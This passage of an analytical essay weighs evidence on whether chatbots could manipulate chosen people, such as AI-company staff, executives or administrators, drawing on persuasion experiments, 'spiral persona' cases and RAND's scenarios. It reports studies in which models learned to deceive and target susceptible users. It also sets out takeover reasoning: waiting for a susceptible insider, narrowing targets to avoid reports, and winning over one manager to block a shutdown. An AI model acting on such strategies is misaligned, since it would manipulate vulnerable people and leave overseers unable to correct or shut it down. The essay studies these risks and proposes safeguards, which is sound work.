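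They anticipate the familiar objection that these people were about to break down anyway. In reply, they imagine a man called John who agrees that flattering a pre-psychotic person is harmful, but regularly tells his pre-psychotic friends that they are uncovering the secrets of the universe. Nobody should give John a lot of power, even if all his friends would have fallen ill without him.

This is a good reply because Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about John's conduct, but it wouldn't help show that John is persuasive. If his friends would have broken down anyway, he is still a terrible friend, but he may be unable to talk a healthy person into anything. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call the cases only "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI might manipulate healthy people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies on the same cases for a much bolder conclusion.

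The comparison with John assumes that the chatbot recognises what is happening. John knows what state his friends are in, but Gemini's opposite verdicts on Brooks's discovery suggest that a chatbot can fail to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the exact reason for John's behaviour doesn't matter when deciding whether to trust him with power, and that seems right. The reason matters more when asking whose ends the users serve, because a chatbot that merely fails to recognise a delusion isn't recruiting anyone.

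### A goal, a copied text or a reflected wish

The spiral personas might have come from a goal inside the model, from the selection of text that people share, or from the users' own wishes. Lopez thinks the parasitic behaviour most likely emerged without anyone planning it, but she takes seriously the possibility that the model had a goal.

The best evidence that the personas have a goal is how alike they are. People with very different interests ended up posting about the same spirals, and some were upset to find that others had "stolen" their insights, which suggests that they had not copied one another. TechRepublic reports that Lopez later got similar behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that can't have learned it from the 2025 posts because its training data ended in August 2024. But these findings show only that several models tend to write about certain themes, which they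 could do without having a goal.

There is better evidence that the personas partly reflect users' wishes. Lopez found personas that opposed the spiral ideas, and their users seemed to oppose those ideas too. An interest in mysticism was among the strongest predictors of who would be affected, along with mental illness and heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics. TechRepublic also describes Anthropic research in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity drew it away from its usual assistant character much more than conversations about coding did. But users didn't all develop new wishes at the start of April 2025, just after GPT-4o changed. Lopez also judged that most of them weren't the kind of people who start such projects.

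Selection explains why the public posts contain so many appeals to spread the word, since users are more likely to share a persona that asks for publicity. It could also work across generations of models. For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), researchers got newer models to adopt Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 2023, with only the instruction "You are Sydney." Text about a persona can evidently carry some version of it into later models. But selection doesn't explain where the spiral themes came from.

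All this could be explained without the chatbots having a goal. Users asked their chatbots personal or mystical questions, GPT-4o was unusually likely to answer in this style, and the personas whose messages requested publicity became the most visible because users shared them.

Researchers could test this more directly by having simulated users talk at length, without any seed, to a model trained before 2025. Some users would want a mystical companion, some would want help with spreadsheets and some would dislike the whole idea of conscious AI. If the personas reflect users' wishes, requests to post or preserve them should come almost entirely in conversations with the first group. A model with its own goal should make such requests to the other groups too, and change its approach when circumstances change. If a user mentioned that publicity would lead the company to delete the persona,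 the model should stop asking for posts and try something else, whereas a model that was merely repeating a successful text would not be expected to adjust.

*CoMPASS* (2026) already uses a similar method. One model plays a user trying to form a bond with a second model, and the researchers score how far the second model goes along. They ran 800 conversations with eight leading models. But the test measures whether a model accepts a bond, not whether it asks for favours. Each conversation also stopped after at most 12 exchanges, while the users Lopez describes had been talking to their personas for weeks.

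OpenAI could measure selection by comparing a random sample of private conversations with the ones users made public. If appeals to spread a persona are common in the posts but rare in the private logs, they are common in the posts largely because users chose to share the conversations that contained them. Selection over many rounds should also make later copies of a seed more effective than the original, which anyone with an archive of the posts could check.

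## Whether influence can be aimed at a chosen person

Nothing in the public record suggests that a chatbot picked out Brooks, Hourican or any other user because of what that person could do. Whether a chatbot could target someone this way depends on which of three abilities it has. The first is to affect someone among hundreds of millions of users, which takes no skill at choosing. The second is to detect which users are susceptible and treat them differently from everyone else. The third, and most demanding, is to influence a particular person whom the system or its operator chose before the conversation began.

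The reported cases are evidence that chatbots affect some people, but not that they could affect a person chosen in advance. ChatGPT has so many users that even if it affected only one in ten thousand, there would be a great many cases, yet an attempt to influence any particular user would almost always fail.

### How a model can learn to single people out

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to single out susceptible users without being told to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved well in almost all their tests. They then trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models, until approval stopped rising.

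The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, some wanted to book a trip, some were considering trying something harmful for the first time, and some wanted agreement about politics. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

Every simulated user in that experiment rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic because many people who confide in a therapist want honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users in the therapy setting into two groups. "Gameable" users approved when the model encouraged their harmful habit, and the others approved of good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.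 The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell.

Suppose each user gives one point for the kind of reply they like and nothing for the other kind. If 98 of every hundred users like good advice and two like encouragement, a model scores 98 by giving everyone good advice and two by giving everyone encouragement. It scores 100 if it can tell the groups apart and give each the reply it likes. That is only two points more than giving everyone good advice, but training keeps pushing the model towards it as long as something in the conversation separates the groups.

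In this case, the model could tell gameable users from others by a short description of the user at the start of each conversation. The descriptions of gameable users implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, which made them fairly easy to identify. But the model also learned to target these users when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible, so any consistent difference between the groups may be enough for targeting.

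The trained model treated a certain kind of user in a certain way, and did so afresh in each conversation, without a list of victims or any memory of earlier conversations. This behaviour was hard to detect. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training. These tests miss a few badly treated users for much the same reason that an opinion survey misses a few people whose views have been transformed.

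However, no real people took part in the experiment. The researchers decided which responses each simulated user would reward, and each therapy conversation had only one reply. The model's target was also a thumbs-up, which is far easier to get than a password. Harmful behaviour also appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to Llama.

### What real users reveal

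Users often give a deployed chatbot clues about themselves, so it would not need a description written by someone else. Among Claude's users, Sharma and colleagues found people who described complete social isolation and called the AI their "only outlet" or "only hope", in conversations of roughly 20 to more than 200 exchanges. A system that had learned the behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiment would have many such clues to use. This doesn't show that Claude or any other chatbot uses them against people, since a good counsellor would notice them too.

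Later experiments have shown that a chatbot with a hidden aim can steer real people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a paper about assistants that exploit customers' vulnerabilities, describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisers a secret objective. The odds that people chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20 per cent of people would have chosen the worse option anyway, a fivefold rise in the odds would increase that share to 56 per cent, and an eightfold rise would increase it to 67 per cent.

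Sabour and colleagues supplied the objective, so their result is evidence of steering but provides little evidence about whether a chatbot would pick out the weakest customers. The best evidence that ordinary training can produce that kind of selection still comes from simulated users.

### Moving people whom a lottery has picked

Randomised experiments come closer to testing whether an AI can influence a particular person, because researchers randomly assign each participant an argument before the conversation starts and the AI can't choose whom it talks to. However, the participants have all volunteered to talk, which a chosen target may never do.

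In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20 per cent and the effect lasted two months, according to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026). The result was encouraging, but it raised the question of whether an AI could lead people into false beliefs as easily as out of them.

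Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that an AI can shift a chosen person's beliefs, at least briefly. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. They then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Half of the conversations lasted about five minutes or less. The standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive, and three of four newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the conspiracies despite its instructions.

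Unlike in the simulated spirals, where the user's own leaning set the direction, here the researchers set it and people followed.

To someone trying to persuade one particular person, the average shift matters less than the share of people who shift a long way. In the first experiment, 7 per cent moved at least 40 points towards the conspiracy when the AI argued for it, and 16 per cent moved that far away from it when the AI argued against it. A persuader would therefore have had about one chance in 14 of moving a given undecided person that far towards a false belief. One participant in the second experiment went from 49 to 99 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.

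That participant's confidence dropped to 10 per cent after a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, the correction left people on average 5.8 points less convinced than at the start. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy received such a correction straight away, as research ethics required, so the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted. A target might recover just as quickly by talking to sceptical colleagues, but perhaps not if the chatbot had already isolated that person.

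The participants also chose the subject, which was something they already half believed. The researchers didn't try to convince them of an idea of their own, as someone with a specific goal would usually have to do.

Private belief also did not reliably lead to public action. People seem to be more careful about repeating a doubtful claim than about believing it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a practice social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. The share who would publicly support the conspiracy rose by less than nine percentage points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. After an AI had argued against the conspiracy, that share fell by 24 points.

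Costello and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to persuade. They measured the gap between how strongly a person would believe the conspiracy if the AI argued for it and if the AI argued against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade and frequent AI users were harder, while age, religion and politics made no reliable difference.

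This bears on the disagreement over whether people at AI companies would be easy to persuade. They probably trust AI more than most people, and they certainly use it more. In these data, the associations with trust and use were opposite in direction and similar in size (5.4 and 4.2 points), so they would roughly cancel out. This is only a guess from an exploratory analysis of ordinary Americans, but it gives little support to either side.

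### Success in one field and failure in another

A persuader who has changed the minds of thousands of people on one subject may still fail to persuade an official on another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while the model secretly argued for one option. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one option.

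The model did much better than the cards on investments, somewhat better on policy and worst on health. It also made people more willing to stake a small bonus on their chosen investment. On policy, it made them more willing to sign a petition but not reliably more willing to donate money, and on health it changed neither measure of behaviour. Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health and more convincing cards may explain part of the gap between topics.

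In some conversations the researchers explicitly told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the policy experiments, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained such tactics with this instruction and 8.8 per cent without it, but in most comparisons the extra manipulation persuaded no more people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of mind. So a model that manipulates more would not necessarily be better at persuading a chosen person.

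Secrecy can also weaken persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61 per cent of people picked a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22 per cent when search results displayed it. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal that it was persuading, the figure fell to 41 per cent. Velez and colleagues found a much larger drop in their eight-week experiment, even though they chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. An AI trying to recruit an engineer would presumably have to hide its purpose, so the lower figures are more relevant to that case.

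### Trust over days and weeks

A determined persuader would take longer than five minutes. Romance scams are a good test because the criminals spend weeks gaining a stranger's affection before they ask for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers thought both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 per cent of the volunteers and the human with 18 per cent. The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

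This is the most direct test of whether an AI can get a given person to perform a chosen act, but it is small, and those percentages represent only ten people and four. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may not have been equally appealing. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and a practised fraudster would probably have done better. The volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each conversation, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. Even so, the experiment shows that an AI can influence people who haven't chosen to use a chatbot, because it can pass for a human in ordinary messages.

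The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has studied attachment on a much larger scale. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make it seek a personal relationship more or less strongly. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. After the month, people with a relationship-seeking version scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 on wanting future AI companionship than people with a version that avoided relationships. They also reported 6 points more sadness each week when the conversations ended.

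The researchers then looked for people who came to want the AI more over the month while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a possible sign of dependence. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of one that avoided relationships. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more for every 11. A company with millions of users should find those numbers alarming. But someone trying to make a particular person dependent would raise the chance by about 4 or 9 percentage points, and the result would be a mild attachment, with no sign that the person would do the AI any favours.

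Users were most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model and less attached to the most intense one, so an AI that pushed harder for a relationship with a reserved target could easily put them off.

An AI may not need to change a person's beliefs or feelings to get information from him. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the Institute's research, Gausen described experiments in which 16,000 people played games of deception. The players had an incentive to keep a secret if they thought their partner was an AI, but the AI systems were still better than humans at getting it out of them. However, a secret in a game is worth very little, and an administrator is likely to guard a real password more carefully.

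### How much personal information helps

Most experiments have found that giving an AI information about a person makes it only slightly better at persuading them. In the largest experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers gave some models the person's opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that also covered age, gender and party. Personal information added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of using it added more than one point. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts added 2.3 points. About 40 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

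Other results conflict. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people got advice about a fictional situation they knew nothing about, and the most persuasive assistant was a neutral one with no personal context. But *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* cites one study in which GPT-4 argued more persuasively when it had personal information about its opponent, and another in which messages written for the individual beat generic ones. The studies define personalisation differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

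Longer acquaintance has not made much difference so far. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations made it seem slightly more like a friend but had no effect on most other measures. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the AI depended more on repeated conversations than on whether it had personal information about them, although that information did affect how they sought advice and what they shared.

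These experiments gave the AI survey answers, a few demographic facts or some weeks of chat. A spy recruiting an official looks for something more specific, such as a gambling debt or a grudge about a missed promotion. Most survey participants have no such secret or don't mention it, so the average benefit of personal information could be tiny even if the right fact were decisive for one person in a thousand. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that an AI can win over anybody once it has a profile of them, but we can infer much less from it about what a system could do with a year of someone's private messages.

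### Waiting for a suitable person

An AI may not need to target a chosen person, because a system that takes part in millions of conversations could wait until it encounters someone who is both useful and susceptible.

Romance scammers already work roughly this way. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work. The interviewees described contacting strangers in large numbers and soon dropping anyone who had little money, seldom replied or stayed doubtful. The gangs can't make a given person fall in love, but they don't need to, because they don't care whose savings they take.

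As the earlier example of the systems administrators showed, an AI's prospects depend on how many people could do what it needs. If *N* people would do, and the chance of capturing each is *p*, then the chance of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The table uses two invented values of *p*. The lower is the 3 in 10,000 from that example, and the higher is for a system a hundred times better at capturing people.

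| People who would do | Chance of at least one if *p* is 0.03% | Chance of at least one if *p* is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Even the better system fails 97 times out of 100 when the target has to be the head of a particular company. The argument from waiting therefore holds only for jobs that many people have.

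Patience helps an AI less than the formula suggests when it needs to persuade one particular person. The formula treats everyone as equally susceptible, but if a few people are susceptible and the rest are immune, talking to an immune chief executive for another five years achieves nothing. But people's circumstances change, and their susceptibility may change too. Hourican was grieving and Gavalas was going through a divorce when they began their conversations, and a system that was always available could still be there when the same person reached a vulnerable time.

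Some tasks also need two people, for example when a company requires a second administrator to approve a change. Suppose two million administrators work in teams of ten, and the AI needs two from the same team. At the lower rate, it would capture 600 administrators, but the expected number of pairs on the same team is only 0.8. That figure holds only if colleagues fall under a chatbot's influence independently. Brooks drew in his best friend, so the true number would probably be higher.

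Besides being present in many conversations, a system that waits for a useful person has to recognise one. This may be easy, since an administrator who asks for help with a server has already revealed his job. The system then has to behave in the right way every time such a person appears. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment did this without any memory linking its conversations, but its training had repeatedly rewarded it for doing so. No company rewards a chatbot in training for finding a network administrator who trusts it too much. To wait for such a person, a chatbot would need a goal of its own or instructions from an operator.

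A system that waits must also avoid detection. A scammer loses almost nothing when a stranger ignores him, but if an AI makes a suspicious request, its company may read the logs the next day. If the AI asked all two million administrators for an improper favour and one in a thousand reported it, there would be about 2,000 reports. If it could first narrow the list to 6,000 people, including the 600 it had captured, the other 5,400 would make about five reports at the same rate. For an AI with many possible helpers, noticing who is susceptible could therefore be more useful than being more persuasive.

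## Whether it reaches people with power

Most of the people in the reported cases had little that an AI could use. Brooks recruited staff for companies, Small wrote scripts, and Hourican had left the civil service. People in powerful jobs may be harder to persuade, but they are also such a small share of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users that they would seldom appear in the news even if they were as susceptible as anyone else.

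### RAND's 49 cases

*Manipulating Minds*, a 2025 national security study by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer at the think tank RAND, examined whether an adversary could use chatbots to cause psychosis on purpose, and which targets would be most vulnerable. The researchers found 49 documented cases, and about half of the people had earlier mental health conditions, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. The study's own key findings put the share at "most", but they count earlier delusions as well as earlier conditions, which may explain the difference.

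Treyger and colleagues considered three scenarios. In the first, which they call epistemic drift, a chatbot reinforces delusions by accident, as ChatGPT apparently did with Torres. In the second, an adversary does it deliberately. In the third, the source is a severely misaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with broadly human abilities and aims that its makers did not intend. The researchers thought the most plausible harms from drift would be limited in scale and would not fall mainly on people in a position to affect national security. They were more worried about the other two scenarios, because an adversary or an AI could target particular people.

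Their judgement about drift is sensible, but we can learn very little about rare jobs from 49 cases. Suppose one adult in a hundred holds a sensitive post, and these people are as susceptible as everyone else. There would still be a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁴⁹) that 49 cases picked at random included none of them.

Matthew Turner, an emergency physician, describes the scenarios in more detail in HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis: The Intersection of Mental Health, AI, and National Security*. At one extreme, delusions turn one part of a population against another, as in the Rwandan genocide. RAND considered this scenario unlikely. At the other, an adversary targets a single intelligence officer, cuts him off from other people, fills his social media feed with conspiracy theories and subtle propaganda, and gets him to use AI more and more compulsively.

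Very little of that campaign depends on the chatbot. A foreign service that could control an officer's friendships and news would already have other ways to influence him, and spies have always used money and grievances to recruit people. Psychosis might still suit an adversary that only wanted to incapacitate the officer, since a man who believes his colleagues are plotting against him is of little use to his agency. But an AI looking for help needs someone who can still do the job, so RAND's main worry includes a good deal of harm that wouldn't gain an AI a helper.

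The researchers also saw limits on such attacks, according to Kiplinger: leading AI companies would probably spot a foreign campaign quickly, many people are not susceptible, and beliefs are hard to turn into actions. People with AI-related delusions more often stop taking their medicine or withdraw from others than attack anyone. Detection by the company is a much weaker safeguard if the AI is misaligned and works inside the company that made it, because the staff who are supposed to notice the manipulation would be among the people it was talking to.

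### The heads of AI companies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a superintelligence could gain enough power to direct a whole country's resources through a human proxy, since Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each gained that much power. To the objection that these men were lucky, the essay replies that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and that an AI could also keep failing until a crisis came along.

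An AI could take a shortcut by persuading the head of an AI company, who already controls software that reaches almost a billion people. According to the essay, such people are likely to be optimistic about AI and, like everyone, are biased towards things they helped to make. To capture Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, an AI would mostly have to convince him that it was a "machine of loving grace", a phrase that echoes the title of his essay on the benefits of AI. The essay also cites Sam Altman's publicly expressed interest in delegating to an AI chief executive.

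These predictions are guesswork, and they don't distinguish between two very different kinds of help an AI might try to get. An optimistic executive may well be quick to believe that his company's new model is trustworthy, because that is close to what he already thinks and hopes. Persuading him to secretly ship spyware to his customers would be far harder, so the argument is much more convincing for the first kind of help than for the second.

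In replies to the essay, one reader asked what an AI would do with a captured chief executive if it still needed humans to keep civilisation running, and how the result would differ from an executive imposing his own values on everybody. Another answered that the AI would convince people that alignment, giving an AI the aims its makers intend, had been solved, speed up the deployment of robots until it no longer needed humans, and then take over. The second reader added that much the same would happen, apart from the takeover, if alignment really had been solved.

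If that is right, an executive whom the model had won over would be very hard to tell from an honest optimist, since both would call the model safe and push to deploy it. But this also weakens the case for worrying about persuasion, because the model would not need to persuade an executive who would have deployed it anyway, whether because he believed in it or because a competitor was about to release one. It is at least as hard to establish that a chatbot caused an executive's decision as that it caused a psychiatric patient's delusions.

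Other readers doubted that the persuasion would work. One argued that evolution had shaped human minds for persuading each other and hardly at all for mathematics, so AI should surpass people at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion. He was unsure, because language models already write good legal arguments. Another pointed out that Charles Manson held his followers with drugs and power games, which are very different from a good debater's skills. An AI would have trouble using Manson's methods on a chief executive, whose days are full of meetings with other people.

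### An investor's posts and the military's chatbots

The best-known case involving a powerful person is ambiguous. Geoff Lewis is the managing partner of Bedrock, a multibillion-dollar investment firm that has backed OpenAI. On 15 July 2025 he posted a video on X about a "non-governmental system" that he said had made him its original target. He said the system had "negatively impacted over 7,000 lives" and "extinguished" 12 people, Futurism reported. He said he had used ChatGPT to uncover it.

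Lewis also posted screenshots of ChatGPT's replies. According to Know Your Meme's *Geoff Lewis SCP Foundation Cyberpsychosis*, the replies appear to borrow heavily from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project whose stories imitate the files of a secret organisation. ChatGPT could easily have produced such text, because the internet contains many of these stories. It may not have needed much prompting, since Tangermann found in *Down the Rabbit Hole* that it would readily lead users into conspiracy theories.

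People in the technology industry worried publicly about Lewis's health, but nobody can diagnose him from his posts, and Futurism warned that health is a delicate matter to judge in a public figure. The posts are evidence that a wealthy man with good connections in the AI industry treated ChatGPT's output as support for an extraordinary claim. They don't establish whether he believed the claim or whether ChatGPT caused him to, and they don't show how much of the story he brought to ChatGPT and how much came from its replies. He asked for nothing on ChatGPT's behalf, however, and an investor in OpenAI cannot alter its models or give orders to its engineers.

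Governments are giving far more people with sensitive jobs access to chatbots. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) describes how the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI service, at the end of August 2026. Both are allowed to handle information that is sensitive but not classified. Kiplinger adds that some military and civilian staff use AI tools their agencies have not approved, and that they may experiment with chatbots in their free time, without their employer's oversight.

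Mieke Eoyang, who was responsible for cyber policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, describes a danger that involves no adversary in Politico Magazine's *'Swarms of Killer Robots'* (2025). She says experts fear that long conversations with a poorly calibrated model could spiral into an unwise escalation of a conflict. An officer who suspects that a neighbouring country is preparing to attack is in much the same position as a user who suspects his colleagues of excluding him. But the officer also has intelligence reports, and staff and superiors who can tell him he is wrong, while most of the users who spiralled had nobody comparable.

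### The chance of a case in a workforce of 5,000

The rates from Scott Alexander's reader survey give a rough idea of how often this could happen by accident. Take an organisation with 5,000 employees, and suppose that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a case in a given year. The chance of at least one case is then

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

Alexander's stricter rate of 1 in 100,000 covers people who became fully psychotic with no known risk factor. At that rate, the chance of a case in a given year is about 5 per cent. On average, the organisation would have a case every two years at the looser rate and every twenty years at the stricter one.

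Very few of those employees could do anything important for an AI. In the table, an assumed 50 of the 5,000 can access the weights of an advanced model.

| Who | Chance of a case within a year at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a case within a year at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone among all 5,000 employees | 39% | 5% |
| Someone among the 50 with access to the weights | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| One named person | 0.01% | 0.001% |

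The last row does not depend on the size of the organisation. A security chief at a large company should expect to deal with a case eventually, but an AI that needed to win over one particular employee this way would almost certainly fail.

The rates are the least certain part of this calculation because they rest on readers' reports about people they know, and the stricter rate rests on only six cases. As a rough check, the Vanderbilt count in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* gives a rate of about 1 in 26,000 a year, which would put the chance for the whole workforce at 18 per cent, between the other two figures. But the count covers only psychiatric patients, so the agreement is weak evidence.

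A workforce is not a random sample of the population either. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, summarises the fixed criteria American officials use to vet people for security clearances. The criteria include drug use and psychological conditions, both of which were common among the cases in Alexander's survey, so the rate of chatbot-driven delusions may be lower among people with clearances. Staff at AI companies, on the other hand, talk to chatbots all day, so their rate may be higher. Age could matter too. Half of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were under 28, and people that young may well be engineers at an AI company but very rarely run one.

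The formula also treats each employee's risk as independent. Colleagues often use the same model, so an update that made it unusually flattering could affect several of them at once. If cases always came in pairs, the expected number would still be half a case a year, but the chance of having any in a given year would fall from 39 to 22 per cent, because the cases would be bunched into fewer years. Those years would be worse for the organisation, particularly if its security depends on two employees checking each other.

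Most importantly, these figures include people with signs of AI psychosis whether or not they do anything for the chatbot. The users who worked on behalf of spiral personas are closer to what an AI would need. If Lopez is right that there were about 10,000 of them at one point, or one in 80,000 users, a workforce of 5,000 had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one.

### What one insider could deliver

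An employee who believed he had something urgent to tell the world would be a poor helper for an AI, because he would probably tell other people. Lemoine emailed his colleagues, and Brooks wrote to security agencies. An AI that needed such a person for a task next month could not rely on him to show up or to keep the task secret.

This evidence is biased, though. The news covers people who announce their beliefs, so capture would look conspicuous in the reported cases even if half of the people affected never told anyone. The hospital cases have a similar bias, because people who can still work normally are less likely to end up in a psychiatric ward.

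Even a discreet insider can do only what his job allows. If copying a model's weights requires approval from two people, one captured engineer cannot do it alone, and if his account cannot reach the weights, his loyalty makes no difference. But AI companies may not apply such limits well. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after an alleged attempt to bug OpenAI came to light in October 2026, researchers argued that AI companies need tighter controls on what their employees can access.

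A chief executive has far more authority, but he too needs other people to carry out his orders. If he told his engineers to hide spyware in the company's products, somebody would have to write it, others would have to review it, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers that dictators faced similar constraints and still got what they wanted built. But dictators had police forces and years to remove anyone who objected. The better answer is that AI may take over the work of the engineers who would have objected. An executive would be much more useful to capture if he could have software written, reviewed and shipped without involving another person.

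Requiring several people to agree can also help an AI. Suppose three managers must all agree before a company releases a model or shuts one down. A manager under the model's influence could not release it alone, but he could keep it running by refusing to approve a shutdown. An AI whose main goal is to stay switched on would therefore need to win over only one of the three. The remedy is to let any one of them order a shutdown, so that the AI would have to win over all three.

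The same applies to people whose job is to raise the alarm. If ten employees each check a tenth of the suspicious events in a model's logs, and one of them has decided to protect the model, a tenth of the warnings may never be raised. If two employees independently check every event, one who stays silent can't suppress a warning as long as the other is paying attention.

### The lucid sympathiser

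An AI would gain far more from persuading someone who was mentally well. Such a person can still hold what psychiatrists call an "overvalued idea", a belief that is held much too strongly but is not a delusion. For example, an engineer who has worked with a model every day for a year might come to think that it is more honest than her managers and that the company treats it unfairly. She might still sleep well, do her job and give reasons for her view. She would not appear in any psychiatric record, and none of the rates in the table covers people like her. They could be far more common than people with AI psychosis, since the campaign for GPT-4o shows that many ordinary users will take a model's side.

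She could help the model without breaking any rule. She might write a slightly more lenient safety evaluation, argue in a meeting for delaying a shutdown, or decide that an odd log entry was not worth reporting. Limits on access would not stop her, because she would be using her access for its intended purpose.

Her colleagues could not easily tell whether the model had influenced her. Serious researchers now study whether AI systems might be conscious, and a person can come to feel concern for AI by reading philosophy. A company that treated this concern as a symptom would be wrong about many of its staff and would teach the others to hide what they thought, so it would do better to watch the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists manipulation among seven possible warning signs that people are losing control of an AI, and its definition includes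 singling out vulnerable users and manipulating human operators. A company could test for this by having simulated employees with different levels of access ask a model the same questions, and checking whether it becomes warmer towards the ones who could help it.

One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagined several such people working together. In his scenario, a likeable but not necessarily very clever AI attracts a handful of talented admirers, who trust one another because they all trust it. Perhaps without being asked, they might introduce it to a politician who normally avoids computers, improve its abilities or discredit its critics. He thought five people with different skills would be "a force to be reckoned with". A group could also get around a rule that requires two signatures, but it is harder to keep a group secret. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of telling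 an outsider in a given year, the chance that at least one of five does so is 23 per cent.

A sympathiser who is thinking clearly also keeps her own judgement. The engineer wants the model to be treated fairly, but she presumably does not want it to deceive her friends or seize power. If it asked her to copy its weights to an unknown server, she might conclude that she had been wrong about it and report the request. To get that kind of help, the AI would have to persuade her that the act was right or hide its purpose.

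## Whether safeguards have raised the bar

Many of the reported cases date from the spring and summer of 2025, when most ChatGPT users were talking to GPT-4o. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, and its competitors have changed theirs. If newer chatbots rarely draw people into delusions, the 2025 cases may reflect a fault that companies have since fixed.

### The rise and fall of GPT-4o

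On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

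User ratings can make training favour flattery even when they count for much less than the main signal. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 7, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. The main signal alone would favour the honest reply. But if the ratings count for a quarter of the total, the honest reply scores 7.25 and the flattering one 7.5, so training favours flattery.

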